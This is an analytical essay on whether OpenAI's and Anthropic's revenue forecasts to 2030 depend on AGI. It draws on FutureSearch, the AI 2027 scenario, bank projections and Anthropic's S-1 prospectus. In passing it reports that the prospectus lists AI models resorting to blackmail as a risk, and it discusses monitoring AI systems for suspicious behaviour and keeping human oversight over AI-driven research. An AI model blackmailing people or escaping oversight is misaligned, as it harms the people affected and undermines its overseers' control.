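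Revenue per user depends on how many advertisements people see and how much advertisers pay for them, and the early evidence is discouraging. According to FutureSearch, the price of showing an advertisement a thousand times in ChatGPT fell from $60 to as little as $25, partly because only about 2% of users' requests involve something they could buy. By late May, one tracker found advertisements in 49% of replies to American users, which leaves limited room to show more there. OpenAI could still expand abroad, since ChatGPT had advertising in only five countries. Advertising agencies were also complaining of weak results in August, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026).

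A smarter model would do little to solve most of these problems. A student who wants help with an essay isn't looking to buy anything, however good the help is. Better models could attract more users or handle more of their purchases, and advertisers may value a chatbot highly because people tell it exactly what they want. But Google and Meta built their advertising businesses without AGI. In 2025, Google earned $295 billion from advertising and Meta earned $196 billion, according to Sophia, in *OpenAI projects $2.5bln in ad revenue this year, $100bln by 2030*. OpenAI's 2030 target is about a fifth of their combined total. To reach it, OpenAI would have to win business from them or persuade companies to spend more on advertising overall.

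Analysts disagree about whether OpenAI can meet its advertising revenue goals. The research firm Emarketer is very doubtful, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's ambitious ad revenue goals look like AI-generated money, analysis says*. New Street Research projects that OpenAI will earn more than $100 billion a year from advertising within four years, according to MediaPost's *How Do You Top $100B In Ad Revenue* (2026).

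Advertising results so far don't clearly support either FutureSearch's forecast or OpenAI's. Advertising has grown faster than FutureSearch expected. In November, FutureSearch predicted a revenue run rate of $1.8 billion for December and gave only a 9% chance of $2.5 to $3 billion, but the run rate has already reached $3 billion. OpenAI's forecast of $2.5 billion for 2026 still looks too high if it means revenue over the whole year. The run rate was only $1 billion at the end of August, so total revenue for 2026 will probably be closer to $1 billion than to $2.5 billion.

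The advertising forecast therefore does not depend on superintelligence. If OpenAI learned that superintelligence would not arrive by 2030, it would have little reason to lower the forecast. The forecast could still be too high, because advertisers may pay less than OpenAI hopes.

### Are the forecasts guesses?

In February 2026, Jim Chanos, an analyst known for his skepticism, suggested that OpenAI's projections might be "just guesses". Martin Peers repeated the remark in The Information, advised OpenAI to stop giving investors long-range forecasts, and asked how anyone could take revenue figures for 2030 seriously.

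Battelle (2025), in *How On Earth Will OpenAI Hit $129 Billion in Four Years?!*, had objected more specifically to the first version of the forecast. OpenAI's revenue was less than $4 billion in 2024, so it would have to double every year for five years to reach $129 billion in 2029, which Battelle called "fantasy".

Two years into those five, OpenAI is well ahead of that pace. It forecast about $13 billion for 2025, and its audited revenue was $13.07 billion, according to RTTNews' *OpenAI Revenue Surges To $13 Bln, But Losses Continue To Mount*. In early 2025 it forecast $29 billion for 2026. It earned about $22.4 billion in the first nine months, and if sales stay at their November level, it will finish the year with about $35 billion, 20% more than it forecast. OpenAI now needs to grow by about 53% a year to earn $125 billion in 2029, or by 78% a year to earn $350 billion in 2030.

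Past growth rates also supported the skeptics. In autumn 2025, Epoch AI looked for companies that had grown from about $10 billion in revenue to $100 billion in three years, as OpenAI planned to do by 2028, and found none. The fastest American companies, Tesla and Meta, took seven years, and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, took five. Epoch AI found only three companies that had more than doubled their revenue in one year after passing $10 billion: Nvidia, the drugmaker Gilead and the gas exporter Cheniere.

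This objection is now weaker because OpenAI's revenue will grow about 2.7-fold in 2026, faster than any of those three managed, and Anthropic's is growing even faster. Past companies are a poor guide to how fast AI companies can grow at this size, but they may still help predict how long such growth lasts. Revenue at Gilead and Cheniere leveled off and then fell after their best years.

OpenAI has been less accurate about its monthly and quarterly sales. It missed monthly revenue targets early in 2026. In October it expected run-rate revenue of $70 billion by the end of the year (Dina 2026, *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*), but the figure was still about $50 billion at the end of November.

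Statements from OpenAI's leaders can also mislead if they don't specify a measure. On a podcast released on October 31, 2025, Altman said that revenue was "well more" than $13 billion a year (Ma, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's revenue is 'well more' than reports*). That was true of run-rate revenue, because the company was earning nearly $2 billion a month by the end of the year, but not of total revenue for 2025. Altman also hinted at revenue of $100 billion by 2027, although the company was then forecasting about $60 billion for that year. It has since raised its forecast to match.

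OpenAI's forecast of $105 billion for 2027 will be hard to meet. If its annualized revenue is $50 billion in December 2026, it will have to grow by about 11% every month through 2027, reaching about $175 billion by the end of that year. OpenAI has grown faster than this for short periods, including more than 20% in July 2026, but its sales were flat in October and November.

OpenAI's forecasts one or two years ahead have been accurate or too low, so "guesses" is too harsh a word for them. The word fits the 2030 figures better. OpenAI more than doubled its 2030 forecast in about a year and a half, adding $176 billion. A company that understood its 2030 market well would not need to revise its forecast so much. An outside estimate offers some reassurance that the numbers are not just a sales pitch. The bank HSBC projected that OpenAI could earn as much as $213 billion by 2030, according to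 Fortune (2026), which is close to OpenAI's own figure from the previous autumn but 39% below the figure it gave investors in July.

### FutureSearch's independent forecast

The forecasting company FutureSearch made its own forecast of OpenAI's mid-2027 run-rate revenue in May 2025, when the run rate was about $8 billion and tripling each year. Its median forecast was $39 billion, and it gave an 80% chance that the figure would fall between $11 billion and $70 billion.

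FutureSearch built the median from four product lines:

| Product line | Median for mid-2027 | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer subscriptions | about $21 billion | 62 million subscribers, up from 15.5 million in January 2025 |
| Business subscriptions | $9 billion | Growth slows to 36% a year |
| API and other sales | $5 billion | A fixed share of total revenue |
| Agents | $3.7 billion | Mostly assistants that people supervise |

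The consumer figure is what remains after subtracting the other three from $39 billion. To reach the median forecast, total revenue would have to roughly double each year, down from the tripling of early 2025. FutureSearch expected competition from Anthropic and others to cause the slowdown.

Revenue would be at the low end of the range, $11 billion, only if most things went wrong. Microsoft would compete with OpenAI, researchers would leave, and a shortage of data centers would limit sales, so revenue might peak in 2026. To reach the high end, $70 billion, OpenAI would need much higher consumer demand and would have to sell agents that could begin to replace workers in customer service, software engineering and research.

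FutureSearch allowed for the possibility of AGI but thought very capable agents unlikely by mid-2027. Its median forecast assumed that OpenAI would have no artificial software engineers or researchers to sell. Most of the agent revenue in that forecast came from 1.1 million people paying $200 a month for assistants such as Deep Research, which searches the web and writes a report. Assuming that AGI won't arrive would therefore hardly change the median, which already left out nearly all the revenue that AGI might bring. It would change the $70 billion case a great deal, although even that case needs only agents as good as ordinary workers in several occupations.

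OpenAI passed FutureSearch's median forecast about ten months early, when its run-rate revenue went above $40 billion in August 2026. By the end of September it was close to $50 billion, which is still inside the forecast's 80% range, but the central estimate was much too low. ChatGPT already has about 100 million paying users, compared with the 62 million subscribers that FutureSearch expected by mid-2027. Coding also helped drive OpenAI's growth in summer 2026, whereas FutureSearch had expected almost nothing from coding agents.

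FutureSearch distinguished between assistants, which a person oversees, and agents, which replace a worker. Coding agents don't fit neatly into either category, because they work alone but a programmer usually checks the result. FutureSearch seems to have been right that few companies would buy complete replacements for their employees this soon, but it underestimated how much they would pay for partial ones.

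FutureSearch has raised its median forecast for mid-2027 several times as OpenAI's sales have grown. It was $42 billion in June 2026, $64.5 billion in August, $92 billion in October and $95 billion in November. The new 80% range is $64 billion to $145 billion, so its low end is near what FutureSearch considered the highest plausible result eighteen months earlier. These increases came mostly from new sales figures. They may have been too large, because the November forecast came before the news that OpenAI's sales had stalled. To get from $50 billion at the end of November to $95 billion in mid-2027, OpenAI would have to grow by nearly 10% a month.

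### How AI 2027 used revenue

FutureSearch also worked on *AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, the fictional company OpenBrain builds AI that speeds up the company's AI research, which leads to superintelligence. This research needs an enormous amount of computing power, and FutureSearch's task was to work out whether a leading AI company could earn enough to pay for it.

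FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue Projections to 2027* therefore starts from the answer. It takes run-rate revenue of about $100 billion in mid-2027 as given and asks how OpenAI could reach it:

| Product line | Early 2025 | Mid-2027 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer | $3.8 billion | $14.5 billion | 3.8-fold |
| Business | $2.3 billion | $17.4 billion | 7.6-fold |
| Agents | $0.5 billion | $62.6 billion | 125-fold |
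| Total | $6.6 billion | $94.5 billion | 14.3-fold |

FutureSearch concluded that OpenAI could reach $100 billion in revenue by mid-2027 only through a huge new business in agents that do whole jobs, including research. It thought OpenAI would need $62.6 billion from agents, two-thirds of the total, if the scenario came true. In its main forecast, which describes what it thought most likely, agents bring in $3.7 billion at the same date.

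*AI 2027* put 2027 revenue at $140 billion for OpenBrain, its stand-in for whichever company is in the lead, so the figure isn't a forecast for OpenAI specifically. The scenario describes a plausible course of events at the fast end of what its writers expected, and they didn't offer the revenue figure as a median.

The revenue in *AI 2027* clearly depends on AI that can replace skilled workers. It doesn't depend on superintelligence, because OpenBrain first earns the money by selling agents, then spends it on the research that produces superintelligence. Someone can therefore believe the revenue forecast without believing the rest of the scenario. The company could earn the money even if its research speeds up less than the scenario supposes.

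Actual revenue is now close to the scenario's path. Anthropic, the current leader in sales, needs to grow its run-rate revenue by only 23% from October's level to reach $100 billion by mid-2027. FutureSearch's latest median forecast for OpenAI is $95 billion, almost exactly the total it once thought possible only if OpenAI had a vast business selling AI to replace workers.

This is some evidence for *AI 2027*, which forecast revenue that most people in early 2025 would have thought absurd. *AI 2027* also correctly predicted that agents would become a major product. But the revenue is coming from somewhat different sources than forecast. FutureSearch ruled out API revenue as a major source of growth, yet about 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from usage fees, much of it for coding tools. Companies are paying nearly as much for AI that helps their programmers as FutureSearch expected them to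 pay for AI that replaced whole categories of staff. A leading company could therefore reach $100 billion in revenue on schedule without the artificial researchers that build superintelligence in the scenario.

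## What Anthropic and its banks expect it to earn by 2028 and 2030

In August 2026, people familiar with Anthropic's finances said the company projected revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion in 2028, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on revenue* (2026). In November, Goldman Sachs forecast that Anthropic would earn $685 billion in 2030, nearly twice what OpenAI expects to earn that year. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.59 billion.

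### Why bankers priced Anthropic on 2028

Investors usually value an established company by its profits, but Anthropic spends so much on computing power and new models that its present profits are a poor guide to what it could earn later. Its bankers instead used a revenue multiple, which is a company's value divided by its revenue. They compared Anthropic with companies such as Palantir, which sells data-analysis software and was trading at 53 times its expected revenue for 2026.

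Anthropic is growing so fast that its valuation as a multiple of revenue depends heavily on the year chosen. It sold shares in November at a price that valued it at about $1.5 trillion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). That is about 28 times its probable revenue for 2026 but less than 8 times its projected revenue for 2028. Bankers don't often use revenue forecasts from two years ahead, but The Express Tribune mentions two recent precedents. Backers of the chipmaker Cerebras pointed to 2028 revenue before its listing, and projections for SpaceX ran to 2029.

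Pricing the shares this way gave Anthropic and its bankers a reason to want a high projection. They also had a reason to be careful, because shareholders tend to punish a newly listed company that misses its targets.

### How Anthropic's earlier projections fared

So far, Anthropic's projections have been much too low.

| Reported in | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 (base case) | $2.2 billion | | $12 billion | |
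| November 2025 | $4.7 billion | $15.2 billion | $38.9 billion | $70 billion |
| January 2026 | | up to $18 billion | $55 billion | |
| August 2026 | | | | $190–200 billion |

The February 2025 figures come from CNA's *Anthropic sees revenue potentially soaring to $34.5 billion in 2027*, whose title gives the company's high case. The next two rows come from The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* and Storyboard18's *Anthropic projects revenue to quadruple this year, report says* (2026). Anthropic's most optimistic case was then $148 billion in 2029, according to LeBigData's *18 milliards de dollars en 2026*. By August, it projected considerably more than that for 2028.

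Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 exceeded the $15.2 billion it had projected for the whole year. Its revenue for the first nine months was $33.24 billion. If November and December only match October, it will finish the year with about $53 billion, nearly three times what it expected in January.

In late 2025, Anthropic also expected its run-rate revenue to reach about $26 billion in 2026 at the upper end, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic lays the groundwork for $300Bn IPO* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic targets gigantic $26 billion in revenue by the end of 2026* compared this with OpenAI's revenue for 2025, although that was revenue for a full year, not a run rate. It also reported that some analysts doubted the projection. Anthropic passed $26 billion by early April 2026, and its run-rate revenue in October was three times that.

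This record is weaker evidence than it looks, because revenue exceeded most of these projections for the same reason, a surge in demand for coding agents. Anthropic underestimated that one surge several times and could just as easily overestimate how long it will last.

Still, Anthropic could meet the 2028 projection with slower growth than it had in 2026. To earn $195 billion in 2028, it would need run-rate revenue of roughly that amount by the middle of the year. Its run-rate revenue was $81 billion in October 2026, so it would have to grow by a little over 4% a month, compared with 14% that October. It could do this by selling improved versions of its current products to more departments of the companies it already serves. The projection therefore doesn't require superintelligence or AGI.

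### Goldman Sachs and New Street Research on 2030

New Street Research, which began covering Anthropic's shares two days before they started trading, expects the company's revenue to be $505 billion in 2030, according to CNA's *New Street starts Anthropic coverage with 'buy' rating*.

| Forecaster | 2026 | 2027 | 2029 | 2030 | Average growth per year, 2026–2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | $52 billion | $136 billion | $442 billion | $685 billion | 90% |
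| New Street Research | $53 billion | | | $505 billion | 76% |

Goldman's figures for 2026 to 2029 come from El Balad's *جولدمان ساكس يتوقع قفزة هائلة في إيرادات أنثروبيك إلى 600 مليار دولار*, an Arabic account of a Financial Times report. They imply growth of about 160% in 2027, an average of 80% a year in 2028 and 2029, and 55% in 2030. If revenue grew 80% in 2028, it would reach about $245 billion that year, a quarter more than Anthropic projects.

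Although growth slows in percentage terms, the annual increases in dollars become much larger. Goldman forecasts that Anthropic will add $243 billion of revenue in 2030 alone. In *The Fantastical Promises of a $2 Trillion IPO*, econjared estimates that this is about equal to Meta's current annual revenue.

News reports give three versions of Goldman's forecast for Anthropic's 2030 revenue. The Financial Times' *Goldman Sachs expects Anthropic revenue to exceed $600bn by 2030* (2026) describes a 130-fold increase in sales. Stanciuc's *Goldman, a lead bank on Anthropic's IPO, sees $685B in revenue* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report of $685 billion, or nearly 150 times the 2025 figure. The headline of Teleborsa's *Anthropic, per Goldman Sachs il fatturato sfiorerà i 700 miliardi di dollari* (2026) rounds this up to nearly $700 billion.

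These figures probably all describe one forecast. Multiplying $4.59 billion by 130 gives almost $600 billion, so the Financial Times seems to have worked from a rounded minimum. Both outlets also got the figures secondhand. Goldman had presented its model orally to a potential investor, and Bloomberg relied on a person familiar with the estimates. Goldman expects $586 billion in revenue from businesses and about $100 billion from everyone else, so a reader could mistake the business figure for a fourth version of the total.

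Goldman had a financial interest in a high forecast. It was one of the main banks that organized Anthropic's share sale and found buyers, and its forecast emerged on the day the bankers began marketing the shares. The banks, led by Goldman and Morgan Stanley, were to share a fee of $550 million, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Before leading SpaceX's share sale in June, Goldman forecast that revenue from SpaceX's AI division would grow a hundredfold, from $3.2 billion in 2025 to $322 billion in 2030.

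Jim Covello of Goldman's research department is less optimistic. In June, he said in Goldman Sachs' *The AI Investment Boom* (2026) that the economics of AI had become more questionable over the previous two years. He complained that the companies buying AI, building models and running data centers had yet to show a return on their spending.

New Street's forecast is 26% below Goldman's. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*, the investment research firm Morningstar expects nearly $360 billion in revenue by 2031. That is about half of Goldman's forecast for 2030. Goldman's financial interest may explain why its forecast is the highest of the three, but Anthropic's revenue would have to grow about sevenfold in five years to reach even Morningstar's.

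### Revenue per gigawatt

New Street also expects Anthropic's computing capacity to grow from 5 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to 30 gigawatts by the end of the decade. The industry measures capacity by the electrical power that data centers draw. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

Dividing each year's revenue by its year-end capacity gives $10.6 billion per gigawatt in 2026 and $16.8 billion in 2030. The 9.5-fold growth that New Street expects therefore combines a 6-fold increase in computing power with a 1.6-fold increase in revenue per gigawatt. Anthropic had already signed contracts for 17 of the 30 gigawatts. At $16.8 billion per gigawatt, those would bring in about $286 billion, well above the company's projection for 2028.

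A 60% rise in revenue per gigawatt over four years is modest, because newer chips do more work with the same electricity and developers keep finding ways to run models more cheaply. But falling prices reduce the revenue from each gigawatt. If the price of a given piece of work halved every year, each gigawatt would have to do about 25 times as much work in 2030 as in 2026 for revenue to rise 60%.

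New Street and Goldman both expect computing to take about the same share of Anthropic's revenue in 2030 as it did in the third quarter of 2026, when it took almost 60%. New Street forecasts computing costs of nearly $314 billion, or 62% of revenue, and Goldman forecasts nearly $400 billion, or 58%. Goldman expects an operating profit of only $65.2 billion on revenue of $685 billion. If they thought Anthropic would have a superintelligence to sell, and no close rival, they would probably expect it to charge far more than the computing costs.

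### Software, office wages and world output

In its prospectus, Anthropic encourages investors to compare its sales with the value of human work. The company says the world's knowledge workers did more than $40 trillion worth of work in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *See How Anthropic Arrived at Its Mind-Boggling $40 Trillion Market Opportunity*. PYMNTS notes in *Anthropic Eyes $40 Trillion Market as Revenue Surges Ahead of IPO* that this is about a third of the world economy.

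A total of this kind, called an addressable market, is what a company could earn if it captured all of the demand, not a forecast of its sales. Software companies have usually calculated it by multiplying the number of possible customers by what each might spend. An investor told Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic wants investors to believe its ‘total addressable market’*, that AI companies instead count the labor their models might replace, because the models can increasingly do a piece of work from start to finish. Such totals can be very large without meaning much. In 2019, Uber claimed an addressable market of $6 trillion by counting travel in all the world's private cars and public transport.

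The $40 trillion also can't be all wages. The investment bank Needham puts the whole global labor market at $56 trillion, according to Asianet Newsable's *How High Can ANT Stock Go?*, and most of the world's workers don't work in offices. The table below uses $28 trillion for office workers' wages, on the assumption that they earn half of the $56 trillion. It also uses Mint's figure of $118 trillion for world output and a rough figure of $1.3 trillion for the world's annual spending on software.

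| Forecast revenue | Compared with software spending | Compared with office wages | Compared with world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's projection for 2028: $195 billion | 15% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| New Street for 2030: $505 billion | 39% | 1.8% | 0.4% |
| Goldman for 2030: $685 billion | 53% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in 2030: $1.36 trillion | 104% | 4.8% | 1.2% |

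The last row adds Goldman's forecasts for Anthropic and SpaceX to OpenAI's forecast for itself. The total may count some money twice, since AI companies buy from one another, but it leaves out Google and every Chinese developer. Anthropic can't reach $685 billion by taking customers from OpenAI if OpenAI also reaches $350 billion, so anyone who believes all three forecasts has to expect customers to spend the whole $1.36 trillion.

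The three companies would need more money than the world now spends on all software. Most of it would have to come from what employers now spend on people, or from the extra income that AI helps employers earn.

### How much work AI would have to do

If AI replaces workers, the share of work it must take over depends on its price. To meet Goldman's forecast, Anthropic's models would have to do about 5% of the world's office work if AI costs half as much as a person doing the same work, and 24% if it costs a tenth as much. For all three companies together, the range is 10% to 48%.

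If AI only assists workers, employers would have to spend an average of $2,400 a year on Anthropic's models for every office worker paid $100,000 for Anthropic to meet Goldman's forecast. That is about the price of ten ChatGPT Plus subscriptions. If only a third of office workers used the models, the cost would be about $7,300 per user. An employer breaks even if AI makes the average worker 2.4% more productive. If AI developers collect a tenth of the value they create, as Epoch AI assumed, productivity has to rise by 24% for Anthropic alone and 48% for all three companies.

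Epoch AI assumed a 10% gain from current and near-term models, so the forecasts probably require better models, wider use or both. Under the most demanding assumptions, AI would do nearly half of the world's office work by 2030. A system that good at office work would be close to AGI, but it wouldn't have to be superintelligent.

### The case that ordinary AI would be enough

The uses of AI reportedly behind Goldman's forecast are mostly familiar. iProUP's *Anthropic prepara una salida a bolsa millonaria* (2026) lists software development, drug discovery, analysis of legal and accounting rules, and industrial automation. Only drug discovery might require abilities beyond those of human experts, and even there a laboratory would pay for a system that did routine analysis faster. Accounts of the Goldman and New Street forecasts mention no assumption about AGI or superintelligence.

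Customers may also buy work that nobody does today. A law firm that now checks a sample of a client's contracts could have AI check all of them. This spending wouldn't come out of anyone's wages, so the percentages above may exaggerate how many workers AI has to replace. In its prospectus, Anthropic similarly describes its near-term opportunity as making knowledge workers "meaningfully more productive".

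Morningstar adds that businesses are still early in adopting AI, and that Anthropic is winning customers outside the technology industry who couldn't build a competing model themselves. If so, much of the growth could come from companies catching up with what today's heaviest users already do.

An estimate from the research firm IDC, which Anthropic cites, gives some support to Goldman's figure but less to the combined total. IDC expects AI to add a cumulative $22.5 trillion to the world economy by 2031, an average of about $3.8 trillion a year counted from 2026. Goldman's $685 billion would be 18% of an average year's gain, and probably a smaller share of the gain in 2030, which should be above average. The three companies' $1.36 trillion would be 36% of an average year's gain, which is a lot for competing sellers to keep. Anthropic says in its prospectus that IDC's estimate may be too low.

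### The case against the forecasts

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, has said there isn't "a chance in hell" that Anthropic will meet its projections. Zvi quoted the remark in October, before Goldman's forecast became public, and replied that the projections were in many ways modest. He offered to bet on them at suitable odds. But Zvi also thinks AI may soon become powerful enough to kill everyone, so his confidence isn't evidence that ordinary AI would be enough to meet them.

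Marcus made the argument in an August essay, which DeLong's *Is Anthropic Making Money?* summarizes. He considered the second quarter of 2026 an anomaly because companies had been urging employees to use as many tokens as possible, SpaceX's AI division had been an unusually large customer, and cheap Chinese models and price wars had yet to take effect. On this view, multiplying that quarter's revenue by four to get a run rate of about $50 billion overstated the trend.

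Anthropic's revenue kept growing through October despite the price cuts, which contradicts that claim. The economist Brad DeLong objected at the time that several of Marcus's main facts were close to hearsay, and that nobody could yet know whether the quarter was a peak or an early point in a steep rise.

Marcus has a better argument against simple extrapolation. Responding to a prediction that Anthropic would earn $2 trillion in 2030, he argued that a baby may double its weight in four months but won't keep doubling every few months until adulthood. Goldman and New Street both assume that Anthropic's growth slows sharply. Its revenue will grow more than elevenfold in 2026, and four more years at that rate would take it to several times world output. The two forecasts could still assume too little slowing, because Goldman's requires growth of about 5% a month for nearly four years. Econjared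 similarly calculates that revenue of $519 billion in 2031 would be more than 14 times what Google earned after five years as a public company, adjusted for inflation.

DeLong's own doubts are about competition. Rivals can train a cheaper model on the answers of an expensive one, so a lead in quality disappears within months and prices fall toward the cost of running the computers. DeLong calls this the "airline scenario", because airlines are extremely useful to their customers but make very little money. *Hyperscalers could end up resembling airlines* (Ma, 2026) reports that Marcus makes the same comparison about the companies that run the largest data centers. DeLong admits he was wrong to be just as pessimistic about Google and Facebook.

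The comparison with airlines is mainly a warning about profit. Airlines take in a lot of revenue, and Goldman expects Anthropic to keep less than a tenth of its revenue as operating profit in 2030. But the competition DeLong describes can reduce revenue too. If prices halved every year, Anthropic would have to do more than 200 times as much work in 2030 as in 2026 to meet Goldman's forecast. By then, customers could probably get work of today's quality for very little from a model they download. To earn $685 billion, Anthropic would need to sell abilities that cheaper models don't have yet.

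The 2030 forecasts therefore require Anthropic's models to keep improving and to stay ahead of cheap rivals for four years, but not to surpass the best human experts at everything. Superintelligence wouldn't guarantee the revenue either, since a rival with an equally capable system could force prices down in the same way. The forecasts could still depend on superintelligence indirectly, if the only way to stay ahead is to do research that might lead to it. Morningstar expects Anthropic's use of AI in its own research to speed up its models' development, and automating that research is central to the plans in Anthropic's prospectus.

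## What Anthropic's prospectus says about AI that speeds up AI research

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which contains its prospectus, became public on October 26. The company amended it on November 2 and November 10. These filings are better evidence than interviews or leaked projections because Anthropic is liable for them. Under American law, people who bought the shares can sue if a registration statement misstated something important or left out a fact that investors needed. They don't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. Suing over an honest opinion about the future is much harder, so Anthropic's statements about what has happened deserve more weight than its expectations.

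### Growth warnings and the long list of risks

Anthropic told investors, "We do not expect our revenue will continue to grow at comparable rates", according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. It added that its growth rate "may not be sustainable", according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026).

The forecasts of hundreds of billions of dollars already assume that growth will slow sharply, so this warning doesn't contradict them or help us choose between them.

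The warning is one of many risk factors, which describe what could go wrong with an investment. Listing a risk does a company almost no harm, while leaving one out can lead to a lawsuit, so companies list nearly everything they can think of. Anthropic's list runs to about 94 pages and includes both local opposition to data centers and AI models that resort to blackmail. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, noted that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Risk factors rarely come with probabilities, and "may" can mean a 1% chance or a 90% chance, so a risk's presence on the list doesn't show that Anthropic considers it likely.

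Some warnings also work as advertising. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* describes the usual registration statement as part due diligence and part sales pitch. A warning that a company's AI might soon become extremely good at research may well attract investors, unlike a warning that a factory might flood.

Companies also have reasons to leave information out of a prospectus. Rivals read it, and a revenue forecast that proves wrong can lead to a lawsuit, so American companies rarely include one. Anthropic's projection for 2028 became public through people familiar with its finances. Anthropic also did not disclose in its draft prospectus how much it spends on safety research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, although it had published a figure for safety's share of its research computing in a blog post that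 month.

Anthropic filled other gaps in the prospectus over time. It left its table of contractual obligations blank through five confidential amendments and the October filing, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026). It filled in the total, $895.4 billion, on November 2.

A long list of risks can understate the largest ones. Zvi complains that Anthropic mentions the danger to human survival only briefly and treats keeping AI under control mostly as an ordinary engineering problem.

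### A market of $30 trillion

Anthropic is much bolder in describing its market. KJZZ's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026) reports that the company believes AI will change every part of the economy more than industrialization, electricity, semiconductors or the internet did.

In August, The Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic expected its addressable market to exceed $30 trillion and would probably discuss the figure with investors. Asianet Newsable compared this with the $2.4 trillion that 191 large and mid-sized American technology companies earned the year before. SpaceX had claimed a market of $28.5 trillion, most of it in AI. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, said SpaceX's estimate for AI was "reaching the end of what's plausible and pushing beyond".

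By October, Anthropic was telling investors that knowledge workers did more than $40 trillion worth of work a year. The figure two months earlier was $30 trillion, and office work doesn't grow that fast, so the two figures probably count different things. Both are too large to tell us much about Anthropic's sales, since even Goldman's forecast for 2030 is only about 2.3% of $30 trillion. AI companies could collect the whole amount only if AI did almost all office work, which would mean AGI.

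### How the warning about faster research changed

Anthropic says in the prospectus that its use of AI "has already been accelerating our research and development". It presents this as a risk as well as an advantage. A flaw in one model could pass into the models it helps to build, where people might struggle to find it. Anthropic could also develop new models too quickly to test them properly.

Anthropic set a threshold for the risk of AI speeding up AI research in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes the precautions it plans to take as its models become more capable. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways the company can meet the threshold. One is to build a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is to observe or expect two years' worth of normal improvement in its models within a single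 year.

A doubling counts only if AI plausibly explains a substantial part of it. Doubling Anthropic's pace just by hiring more people and buying more computers would not meet the threshold. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the pace of progress is harder than doubling researchers' productivity. Suppose a researcher spends half the week writing code and the other half waiting for experiments to finish. AI that writes the code instantly would let the researcher finish twice as many projects, but the company might not have enough computers to run twice as many experiments. Some of the extra projects might also be less useful than the ones the researcher would have chosen first.

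Anthropic changed what it told investors about the threshold twice in fifteen days:

| Date of filing | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| October 26 | It might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
| November 2 | It had missed an acceleration in this way before, and it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 10 | It had met the threshold, based on its overall pace and the future models it expected |

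The November 10 statement is stronger than an ordinary risk factor because it reports a decision Anthropic has made, but that decision depends on a forecast. On November 9, Anthropic published a safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest model, and said it did not think the model had met the threshold, although it was uncertain. Zinner points out that Anthropic doesn't tell investors which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when.

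There are two reasons to take the announcement seriously, though it may have been partly a sales pitch, since Anthropic set the price range for its shares in the same filing. First, under its policy, Anthropic plans to respond to reaching the threshold by recording all critical AI development work, watching for suspicious behavior by both people and AI systems, and submitting its risk reports to outside reviewers, all of which takes time and money. Second, METR, an independent nonprofit that tests AI models, had access to Anthropic's confidential data and thought it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by July, according to its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

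### Is "closing the loop" the business plan?

Zvi reads the prospectus as a plan to automate AI research. In his reading, the core of Anthropic's business plan is "closing the loop", which he equates with recursive self-improvement, and the company tells investors it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this.

Other statements in the prospectus support the first part of this reading better than the second. Anthropic uses Claude to develop new models and expects to do so more. It also warns that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" that don't take them, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. This warning implies that Anthropic expects slower research to hurt its business, but it could lose some sales as a result without losing to its rivals altogether.

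The plan is more demanding the further Anthropic means to close the loop. Claude might propose an experiment, write the code, run it and suggest what to try next, while a person decides which results to use in the next model. If Anthropic closed the loop completely, Claude would make the final decisions too. Even the partial version is a form of recursive self-improvement, because each better version of Claude would speed up work on its successor, although Sarma and colleagues would not use the term until AI did nearly all of the research.

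Anthropic told investors on November 2 that it does not expect to be able to safely let Claude design the company's most advanced models entirely on its own. Even if this becomes technically possible, Anthropic does not expect to allow it without effective human oversight and a good understanding of the process, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026). The company is considering changing its policy to keep people in charge of the work.

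Anthropic's plan seems to be for AI to do a growing share of the research while people still direct it. If Anthropic's revenue depended on fully automating the research, the company would be telling investors that it doesn't expect to do safely what its business requires.

### From revenue to AI researchers

The argument that Anthropic's revenue depends on automated research rests on three claims: that revenue requires leading models, that leading models require faster research, and that faster research requires AI systems that can do research.

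There is good evidence that revenue requires leading models. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic says that new releases drive usage and revenue, and that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of them to stay competitive. Yeni Şafak reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of revenue in a recent quarter. That percentage overstates how much Anthropic needs new models, because customers tend to switch to the latest model when it comes out, and many would have kept paying for the old one if there had been nothing newer.

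On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open-weight models processed more than half of the text traffic in August, up from 13% in April, but Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending. Developers apparently gave much of their routine work to cheap models and paid far more for work that needed a better one.

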